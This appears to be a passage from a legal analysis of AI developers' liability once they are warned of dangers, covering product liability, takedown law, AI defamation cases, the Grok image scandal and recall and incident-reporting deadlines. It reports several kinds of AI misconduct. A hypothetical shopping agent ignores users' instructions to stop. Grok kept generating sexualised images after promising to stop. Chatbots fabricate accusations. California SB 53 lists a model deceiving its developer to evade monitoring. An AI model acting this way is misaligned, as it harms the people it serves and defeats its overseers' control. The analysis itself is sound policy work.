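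Open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, is harder to classify. Ramakrishnan thinks a court might treat it as commercial distribution if the developer expected a business advantage, but almost certainly would not if the developer had no commercial motive.

These gaps matter because developers discover many dangers before release, when only their own staff and outside testers are using a model. Anyone the model harms at that stage will usually have to rely on ordinary negligence.

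### The EU's new directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and treats its developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Ramakrishnan draws a similar line in US law.

The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its consumers cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law consistently with the directive as far as they can.

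Liability under the directive is strict. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not what the developer knew. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Under the old 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. This defence now fails if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that could have sent a safety update and did not may therefore have to pay for the resulting harm, although the directive does not itself oblige anyone to issue updates.

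A manufacturer can still use the development-risk defence if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Countries that already exclude this defence, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to do so.

The defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company knew. An outside tester found the shopping agent's fault in 200 ordinary runs, so the developer could hardly argue that nobody could have found it, even if no one there opened her email. Avoiding product testing therefore helps a company much less under the directive than under rules based on what it actually knew.

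The directive also gives European claimants a limited version of US discovery. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A claimant could use this to obtain the results of the developer's retest.

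### The shopping agent under section 10 and the directive

The allergic boy's family would have a good case under section 10 in a state that follows it and treats the agent as a product. The retest shows that the developer knows of the fault. The developer has an account for every customer, and few customers have reason to suspect that the agent sometimes ignores them. It can warn them through the app, and they can then check their orders or disconnect their payment cards.

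The risk also seems large enough to justify the burden of warning customers. At about 150 failures a month, the agent would ignore 1,800 instructions to stop in a year. Even if only one failure in 1,000 injured somebody, roughly two people would be injured each year, and a message in an app costs very little to send. The developer's main loss would be customers who stopped using the agent after reading the message, which is a poor reason not to inform them.

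The family would still have to prove causation. The developer would argue that the mother should have checked the delivery and that, since she did not, she would not have read a safety notice either. A heeding presumption, under which a court assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning, would help the family.

The developer's duty is less clear if it only supplies its model to other companies, which build it into their own shopping apps. Like McMillan, the developer may not know who the final users are, and a court might find that it owed them no warning.

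Under the directive, the family would have to prove that the agent's failure to stop was a defect and that it caused the boy's injury, which counts as damage. They would not need the tester's email to prove what the developer knew. A customer who lost only money would recover nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

### Whether a warning is enough

A carmaker that finds a fault has to trace the owners and persuade them to bring their cars in for repair. An AI developer can change a hosted model for every user at once because the model runs on the developer's servers, so only warning users seems like a weak response.

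Suppose 40 per cent of customers read a warning about the shopping agent and protected themselves. The other 60 per cent would still experience about 90 of the 150 failures each month. A repair that prevented only half of the failures would leave 75, without depending on customers to read a warning. The developer could probably do better by using ordinary software to block the agent's payments as soon as a customer pressed a stop button, rather than relying on the model to stop.

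US law does not clearly require a developer to repair an AI agent after a danger is reported. The developer could cite section 11 and argue that a duty to repair the agent amounts to a duty to recall it. But the main argument for section 11 hardly applies to a hosted model, because the developer has no scattered units to find and one update reaches every user. The argument that agencies should decide is also weaker because, as Ramakrishnan observes, AI development in the US lacks a regulatory regime like those for cars, chemicals and consumer products.

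A plaintiff might also get around section 11 as Lance's estate did. Each new session with a hosted model resembles a fresh supply of the product. A developer that keeps the agent running after the retest is therefore supplying a product it knows to be faulty, not just failing to recall one it sold earlier. If courts accepted this view, the ordinary duty to warn at the time of sale would apply to every session, and customers could rely on it even in states such as Illinois that reject a post-sale duty.

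Under ordinary negligence, too, a jury that compares the cost of a payment block with the harm it would prevent could easily decide that a warning alone was careless. The California court thought such a finding possible in the case of the manufacturer that offered a $500 repair. The preamble to the EU directive is more explicit, stating that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

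But changing a live model has its own risks. An update that made the agent more obedient might also make it abandon orders halfway through, for every customer at once. Reasonable care would probably include testing the update first, and warning customers or pausing purchases in the meantime. Notifying customers would still be useful after the repair, because some who told the agent to stop last month may not have checked what it bought afterward.

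A developer gives up much of this control when it releases a model openly. Later repairs reach only the people who choose to install them, and the developer may not know who has a copy. It could post a notice on the download page, but a court might well decide, as in McMillan's case, that the developer could not identify the users or reach them effectively. Open release can therefore reduce a developer's duty under section 10 as well as its ability to fix the danger.

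## Notice-and-takedown, and its use for AI output

Notice-and-takedown rules specify in advance how a company should respond to a warning, whereas product liability law usually leaves a jury to decide this years later. An online service keeps its safe harbour only if it removes unlawful material after someone reports it. Legislators wrote these rules for files that users upload, but courts and lawyers are now working out how far similar rules could apply to AI output.

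### The US copyright procedure

The best-known version is section 512 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the DMCA. Takedown matters most for hosts such as YouTube, which store what their users upload. To qualify for the safe harbour, a host must register an agent to receive notices. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must apply that policy reasonably. A dispute then goes through five steps:

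1. Notice. The copyright owner sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing material, with enough detail for the host to find it.
2. Removal. The host removes the material or blocks access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours or days.
3. Telling the user. The host promptly informs the person who uploaded the material.
4. Counter-notice. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can say so in a signed statement, under penalty of perjury, and must agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
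5. Restoration. The host forwards the counter-notice to the owner and restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the owner reports having sued the user.

This procedure avoids many of the usual arguments about what a company knew. The host chooses who receives notices, so it can hardly argue that one went to the wrong person. A valid notice also identifies specific material, which gives the host the kind of knowledge that mattered in Viacom's suit against YouTube.

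Courts normally disregard a seriously incomplete notice when deciding what the host knew. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and gives the sender's contact details, courts disregard it only if the host promptly tried to help the sender correct the rest. A host therefore can't safely ignore a clear warning just because it lacks a signature.

A host that ignores a valid notice loses its safe harbour for that material, and one without a working repeat-infringer policy loses it altogether. Neither failure makes the host liable by itself. The owner still has to sue and prove that the host broke copyright law.

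The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to illegal content of every kind. Under article 6, a host is not liable for material it stores for a user as long as it does not know the material is illegal (Crowell & Moring, *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*, 2024), but it must act quickly once it does know. Article 16 requires every host to give anyone an easy electronic way to report specific items (Better Regulation, *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*), whereas a DMCA notice must come from the copyright owner or its agent. A notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination" (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). A European host can therefore leave doubtful material up with less legal risk than an American one, which risks losing its safe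 harbour if it fails to act on a valid notice.

### Cox v. Sony

Copyright owners also used notices to argue that a company had contributed to its users' infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ruled out that argument in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that, over two years, the internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 notices that its subscribers' connections had been used to share music illegally, and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. That is about one for every 5,100 notices. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) adds in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Cox gave subscribers 13 strikes, starting with polite requests, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

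An appeals court had already ruled that Cox's policy on repeat infringers was too weak to qualify for the safe harbour. A jury then awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. On appeal, the judges upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement but ordered a new trial on damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Sony objected that this would leave the DMCA's safe harbour with nothing to protect providers from. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates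 defences and does not make anyone liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new rule. She would have kept allowing suits for aiding and abetting, in which courts can sometimes infer a company's intent from what it knew. Cox would still have avoided liability, because a notice identified the connection but not the person who had used it. Sotomayor warned that the new rule left internet providers with no realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew, and would make the safe harbour obsolete.

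Her warning points to a general limit on notice-triggered liability. A safe harbour gives companies an incentive to act only if they fear liability outside it. Cox received far more written warnings than most AI developers will ever receive about a single danger, but it had little legal reason to act on them once it no longer faced liability for ignoring them.

Ochoa nevertheless expects hosts to keep removing material. Unlike access providers, they may face direct liability for copies on their own servers. They may also face vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it has the power to stop. Neither depends on knowledge of the infringement, and the safe harbour protects against both.

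At least one judge has also let claims proceed despite *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes the case, in which a photographer alleged that Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 of his takedown notices. The judge reasoned that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This distinction may not survive an appeal, because ignoring notices does not obviously encourage people to infringe.

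### Output that belongs to the developer

*Cox* protects AI developers most clearly against complaints about what users did. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that awareness of misuse should not make the developer of a general-purpose AI tool liable for contributing to it. The New York Times and other news publishers had claimed that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. They dropped that claim after *Cox*, and Judge Sidney Stein dismissed it permanently in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

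But a model does more than store or transmit what its users make. It generates the text or picture itself, so a plaintiff can argue that the developer infringed directly. *Cox* did not change the rules on direct infringement, which requires neither knowledge nor intent.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. used this argument against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They alleged that Hailuo produced near-perfect likenesses of their characters, and that MiniMax kept offering the service after they sent it a letter documenting the infringements. In May 2026 a federal judge allowed claims of direct and contributory infringement to go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the contributory claim survived because MiniMax had used the characters in its advertising. This is the kind of encouragement *Cox* requires, and the studios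 could have shown it without the letter.

Plaintiffs can also sue over one part of a product. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a suit by authors against the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose AI toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. The toolkit as a whole has many lawful uses, but the judge accepted that the scripts might have no lawful use and refused to dismiss the claim. The same approach could work against a single chatbot feature.

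Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is relying on *Cox* in its dispute with Disney and Warner Bros. The studios say Midjourney intended to make infringement easier and could be vicariously liable in any case, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026).

Developers may find the DMCA's safe harbour equally hard to use for their models' output, because it covers material stored "at the direction of a user". A gallery where users post AI pictures probably qualifies, but a picture that the model has just generated fits that wording much less well, so removing it promptly may not protect the developer.

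*Cox* is also a copyright ruling and does not alter state negligence law. The developer of the shopping agent could not cite it as a reason to ignore the tester's email, because the family of the boy with the peanut allergy would be suing over what the developer's own product did.

### Mistaken notices and over-removal

The largest study of how takedown works is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They took a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search by automated systems over six months. In 4.2 per cent of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to be protecting, which would mean about 4.5 million mistakes across the full set. Nearly 30 per cent of the sample was questionable in some way, for example because the use might have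 been lawful or the notice gave too little information.

A questionable notice may still be correct, since no court examined these requests. Search results also differ from hosted files because a search engine often has no relationship with the person whose page it removes. The 30 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that senders are careless than of how much lawful material disappears.

The researchers also looked at requests to Google's image search, where about 70 per cent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of them. An AI developer that opened a public channel for safety reports could face the same problem, and would need a way to stop one sender from overwhelming it.

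Newer figures come from YouTube's Content ID, a private system that compares uploads with copyright owners' files and acts without a formal DMCA notice. YouTube reports that the system made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed only 3.7 million of them, or 0.5 per cent, but won about 60 per cent of those disputes. At least 2.2 million claims were therefore mistaken. The true number is probably higher, because some uploaders with a good case will not have bothered to dispute the claim.

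Services over-remove mainly because keeping material up costs them more than taking it down. A host that removes material in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure is generally safe from a suit by the uploader. If it keeps the material and loses in court, it owes at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). If a video earns the host $20, then even at the $750 minimum, the host loses money on average by keeping it when the chance of being held liable is above about 2.7 per cent.

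Section 512 also places heavier requirements on the user than on the sender of a notice. Senders swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, and they pay damages for a false claim only if they knowingly misrepresented something important. To contest a removal, users have to swear to a good-faith belief that it was a mistake, give an address and accept the risk of a lawsuit. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that users rarely send counter-notices.

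Over-blocking by an AI system would be even harder to correct. People usually find out when a platform removes their video. But if a developer responds to a mistaken report by making its model refuse some harmless chemistry questions, the people who would have asked them lose no file and receive no notice, so they may never learn that there is a mistake to appeal.

### Notice-and-blocking for false statements

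AI models sometimes invent damaging claims about real people. Under US defamation law, the victim has to show that the statement was false, that it reached someone else, and that the publisher was at fault. Public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

Notice matters most to public figures, because a developer is very unlikely to know in advance which falsehoods its model will produce. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh described how a warning could give the developer that knowledge. In his example, a chatbot had invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and made up newspaper quotations about it.

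Under Volokh's "notice-and-blocking" model, R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not exist. An employee can check this with a simple search. The company then adds the claim to a table of statements its chatbot should not make, and a separate program checks each answer against the table before the user sees it. If the company fails to act within a fairly short time, it is knowingly or recklessly spreading a falsehood.

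Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for selling a defamatory book once someone has told it what the book contains. He also cites a newspaper that lost in the U.S. Supreme Court after nobody on its staff listened to tapes that might have disproved its story.

The proposal has sensible limits. A company would only have to take reasonable steps, and Volokh is also inclined to excuse it from investigating when a credible source has made an accusation that the subject denies. This exception resembles the Digital Services Act's rule that a notice creates knowledge only if the illegality is easy to see. Both rules work best for claims that an employee can check in minutes, but many reports of dangerous AI behaviour can't be checked that quickly.

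He also considers precautions that a company could take without waiting for a complaint. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he recounts how ChatGPT told him that a law professor had faced allegations of plagiarism, but withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. A company could have its model recheck accusations automatically. This would protect people who can't send a notice because they never learn what a chatbot has said about them.

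Volokh expects liability to lead companies that fear juries to keep their models from saying some things about real people, including true things. He also worries that new companies will be less able than OpenAI to afford lawyers and insurance.

John Goldberg, another law professor, reviewed Volokh's work in Jotwell and found most of it persuasive, but thought that victims would win less often than Volokh expects. A man who lost a job because an employer read a chatbot's false answer about him would have a strong claim. A woman who hears from a friend that a chatbot calls her a criminal, but does not know who else has seen the answer, would struggle to prove any loss. A prominent disclaimer would not defeat her claim outright, but might make a judge doubt that anyone had believed the statement. Goldberg also thinks Congress may well give AI companies immunity, as it did for internet platforms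 in the 1990s, so he worries more about too little liability than too much.

Goldberg's point about proof matters for deterrence because, if few victims can show how much a falsehood harmed them, a company may find it cheaper to ignore their letters than to build a filter.

### Defamation suits against AI companies

Two lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that most US defamation suits over AI output had been dismissed or quietly settled by December 2025. They still advised companies to set up a takedown process, because courts would probably treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard.

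*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how weak a claim can be without notice. ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized this was false and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding that the journalist had not taken the output as fact, that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage. Because Walters had not asked for a correction before suing, Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages.

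Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, did complain to Meta before suing it in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and that the problem continued for months after he reported it. Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in AI. His complaints seem to have got him a result, but no court decided what they obliged Meta to do.

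His suit against Google has gone further. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck says he sent Google cease-and-desist letters over roughly two years while its models kept linking him to crimes, according to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. Google replied that most of the claims concerned errors in its Bard chatbot that it had addressed in 2023, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

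She has not ruled that Google defamed Starbuck. If the case reaches trial, his letters, like the attorneys general's letter to OpenAI, will be evidence only about what the company did after receiving them. Google could also argue that a letter about one false accusation did not warn it of a different one.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can probably meet Goldberg's objection about proof. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The company sued in March 2025, and a dispute over which court should hear the case has since slowed it.

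A letter from Wolf River to Google claimed more than $24 million in damages. This showed that the dispute was large enough for federal court and started the time limit for moving it there. Google missed the deadline, so a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The state court has not yet decided whether Google is liable.

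A German court has ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had confused two Munich publishers with other companies and described them as known for dubious business practices. Google did not correct the summaries after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026). *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the court held Google responsible and ordered it to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google said it would appeal.

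### The Take It Down Act and Grok

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, covers sexual images published without the consent of the person they show, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

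This rule is stronger than the DMCA's because it does not depend on a safe harbour. Ignoring a valid notice is itself a violation, so a platform could not escape liability by showing a lack of intent, as Cox did. But the Act has no counter-notice process, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so they have even more reason to remove too much.

It also applies mainly to services where users share material with the public. X clearly qualifies, but an image generator that someone uses in private may not, even if it made the image.

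The weakness of removing images one at a time became obvious shortly before the 48-hour rule took effect. Around the start of 2026, X users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or wearing less, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, Grok would have made more than 500,000 new images within the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

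Individual complaints seem to have achieved little. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026. She alleged that Grok acknowledged her objection to sexualised pictures of her and promised to stop, but then made more.

Pressure from governments had more effect. Regulators in several countries demanded explanations or opened investigations in early January. X first restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Two days later, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

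Grok began posting far fewer sexualised images in its public replies, but Reuters reporters found that the chatbot itself would still make them. They uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January, and in 29 of 43 attempts about ten days later. So xAI responded to the warnings within weeks, but mostly where the public could see the results.

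In May 2026, Minnesota's legislature passed a law banning AI "nudification" technology itself, with only one lawmaker opposed. xAI sued in late July, days before the law was due to take effect, and a federal judge refused to block it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Under such a ban, victims do not have to find and report each picture, which is a large advantage when a tool can make thousands an hour.

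### Deleting a file and changing a model

A host can find a file by its address, delete it, check that the page is gone and use a digital fingerprint to find exact copies. A false claim about R.R. has no address inside a language model. The model generates the claim each time from billions of numerical weights, which also produce its other answers. Two users who ask about him may get the same accusation in different words, and a third may get none.

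Developers have two main ways to respond to a notice. They can put a filter between the model and the user, as Volokh suggests, or retrain the model to make it less likely to produce the output.

A filter is quicker. An employee can add an entry the same day and remove it if the complaint turns out to be false, and the dated entry helps show that the company acted. But it is hard to decide how much to block. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month about a politician and falsely calls her a convicted fraudster in 200 of its answers. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the false answers and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of the others would stop 180 falsehoods and 294 harmless answers, and would let 20 falsehoods through.

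Blocking every answer that contains her name would stop all 200, but would also block the 9,800 harmless ones. A filter that matched only the exact sentence in her complaint would block almost no harmless answers, but would miss most paraphrases.

Retraining can deal with paraphrases and related errors together, and the improvement applies wherever the developer uses the model. But it takes longer, and changing the weights can affect answers unrelated to the complaint. It is also hard to prove that retraining worked. If the retrained model gives 300 clean answers in a row, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean answers.

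A developer that hosts its own model would usually do best to add a filter at once and then fix the model in a later version. Open release makes this harder, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

The shopping agent's payment block is an unusually good filter because it does not have to interpret language. Dangerous capabilities can rarely be blocked so simply. If a tester reports that a model wrote a working computer worm, blocking that exact code does little, since the next user can ask for a variant. Blocking all requests about worms would obstruct the people who defend networks against them.

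A takedown rule for AI would have to define what the developer must stop. If it covered only the reported output, a developer could comply by blocking that one output and leave the danger in place. If it required the developer to stop every similar output within 48 hours, the only sure way to comply might be to switch the feature off. A short deadline for a temporary block, followed by a longer one for a tested repair, would suit the technology better.

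## Recall and incident reporting: deadlines that start with knowledge

A takedown deadline starts when somebody outside the company sends a notice. Recall laws also require a company to report dangers it discovers itself. Two long-standing US rules of this kind cover vehicles and household products, and recent AI laws set similar deadlines. How well these rules work depends largely on which event starts the deadline.

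### Five working days for a vehicle defect

The Code of Federal Regulations, in *49 C.F.R. PART 573*, gives US carmakers five working days to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after it "has been determined to be safety related". Either the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA can determine this. International Harvester, a truck maker, asked for 15 days, according to a reply from NHTSA's Carter (1971) in *FMVSR INTERPRETATION*, but the limit is still five. A manufacturer that lacks some of the details can send them later.

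The rule sets no time limit on the investigation before the determination, so a company could delay its report by never formally deciding that a defect exists. A federal court partly closed this gap in a 1983 case against General Motors (GM), holding that the duty to report also arises when a manufacturer should have determined that a defect existed. But NHTSA can enforce this only if it finds out what the manufacturer knew.

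After reporting, the manufacturer has 60 days to notify owners, and it must repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations was about $139 million.

Congress added a second kind of reporting in 2000, after crashes involving Firestone tyres. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put it into effect. Manufacturers now regularly send the agency data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they think a defect exists, so they can't postpone these reports by continuing to investigate.

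### The GM ignition switch

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it off while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, steering and braking became harder, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers knew about the stalling by late 2004, around the launch of the Chevrolet Cobalt. In 2005 the company rejected a repair that would have cost about a dollar a car. The engineers treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that they had not realised the switch also disabled the airbags, although GM had designed the airbags to work that way.

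In December 2005 GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The bulletin avoided the word "stall", which staff thought might attract NHTSA's attention. In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see why the newer ones were safer. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch to airbags that had failed in a fatal crash. GM had a copy of his report but still did not recall the cars.

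A lawsuit exposed the change. Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in Georgia in 2010 after her Cobalt lost power. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared switches from different years and found the redesign, and the lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with it under oath in April 2013.

GM decided on a recall on 31 January 2014 and told NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later. The report was therefore on time if the deadline ran from GM's formal decision, but years late if it ran from when GM should have decided. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had missed the deadline and paid a $35 million penalty, the maximum at the time and about two hours of its revenue. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch.

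In September 2015 GM paid another $900 million to resolve criminal charges of wire fraud and hiding the defect from NHTSA. It accepted prosecutors' account that some employees understood by about the spring of 2012 that the defect could keep airbags from deploying. Prosecutors charged no individual employees.

GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor, 2015) reports that the independent administrator of GM's compensation fund had acknowledged 104 by the early summer of 2015. The final count was 124.

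NHTSA's investigation also uncovered a 2008 GM training presentation on how to write about safety problems. It listed 69 words and phrases for employees to avoid, including "defect" and "safety" as well as lurid ones such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus". Instead of calling a part defective, employees were supposed to write that it "does not perform to design". Guidance like this makes a late report easier to defend, because the deadline starts when the manufacturer determines that a defect is related to safety, and that determination is hard to record without those two words. GM agreed with NHTSA to stop discouraging employees from using them.

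The regulator missed chances too. In 2007, NHTSA staff proposed investigating the Cobalt's airbags, but the agency decided against it. Steinzor quotes a report in which Republican congressional staff blamed the wider recall crisis on NHTSA's "lack [of] focus and rigor". Sending a regulator more information does little good if the regulator does not act on what it already has.

### Lawsuits that lead to recalls

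Lawsuits like Melton's have helped prompt other recalls. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, examined recalls including those of the ignition switches and Takata's exploding airbags. According to Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, the study found that private lawsuits play a substantive role in the recall process and uncover important safety information. The center campaigns for people's right to sue, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Melton case supports it. Her parents' lawyer had a reason to pay for an engineer and the power to question GM's staff under oath.

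Because Reynolds started from recalls that happened, we can't tell from the study how many defects lawsuits failed to expose. Litigation is also slow and usually begins after someone is hurt. Melton's parents sued more than six years after GM's engineers had first considered a repair. If a lawsuit ends in a confidential settlement, other drivers may get no warning from it.

### 24 hours for a consumer product

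Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import or sell most household goods to report hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A company has 24 hours to report after it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Unlike a carmaker, it can't wait until it has decided that the defect exists.

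If a company is "truly uncertain" whether it has to report, CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows it a reasonable time to investigate, though the agency encourages companies to report while still investigating. The regulations normally limit an investigation to ten working days.

The rule also covers warnings that stall inside a company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section on counting time, a company is treated as knowing whatever has reached an employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information". That employee should normally need no more than five days, excluding weekends and holidays, to pass it to the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. Another section, *Imputed knowledge* (2014), treats the company as knowing what it would have learned if it had checked complaints with due care.

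If section 15(b) covered the shopping agent, its developer would have had at most five working days to pass the tester's email to the right person, ten to investigate and one to report, or just over three weeks in total. Cancelling the retest would not have gained the developer more time, because the CPSC would assume the developer knew what a reasonable investigation would have found.

After receiving a report, CPSC staff assess the hazard. The company usually agrees to offer customers a repair, a replacement or a refund, and the agency can order it to do so after a hearing. Since 2022, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations has been $17.15 million. The penalty applies to companies that "knowingly" fail to report, and the statute defines knowledge to include what a reasonable person would have known. A knowing and wilful failure is a crime punishable by up to five years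 in prison.

Lawsuits can trigger a separate reporting deadline. Arnold & Porter (2008) explains that a manufacturer must notify the CPSC if it settles or loses three or more lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model within a set two-year period. This rule requires no judgement about whether the product is defective, but it applies only after at least three lawsuits.

### Gree's dehumidifiers

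By September 2012, the Chinese appliance maker Gree and its US sales company had received reports that their dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. They did not tell the CPSC for at least six months and kept selling the machines. Gree recalled more than two million dehumidifiers in September 2013. By late 2016, it knew of about 450 fires and $19 million in property damage.

In March 2016 Gree agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million, then a record for the CPSC. The agency alleged that Gree had reported late, given it false information, and sold machines with a safety certification mark knowing that they did not meet the standard.

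The criminal case took until October 2021, when Gree's US company pleaded guilty to failing to report and two other Gree companies entered a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. The three companies agreed to pay $91 million in total, plus compensation to victims. The Justice Department described it as the first criminal case against a company under the Act.

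Prosecutors also charged two executives of the US company, Simon Chu and Charley Loh. In November 2023, a Los Angeles jury convicted them of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025, a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40.

A possible prison sentence probably influences a manager more than a fine that shareholders pay. But the sentences came almost 13 years after the first warnings and were the first anyone had received for this offence. Most managers who delay a report can still expect, at worst, a civil penalty for their company.

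### Deadlines for AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

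The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

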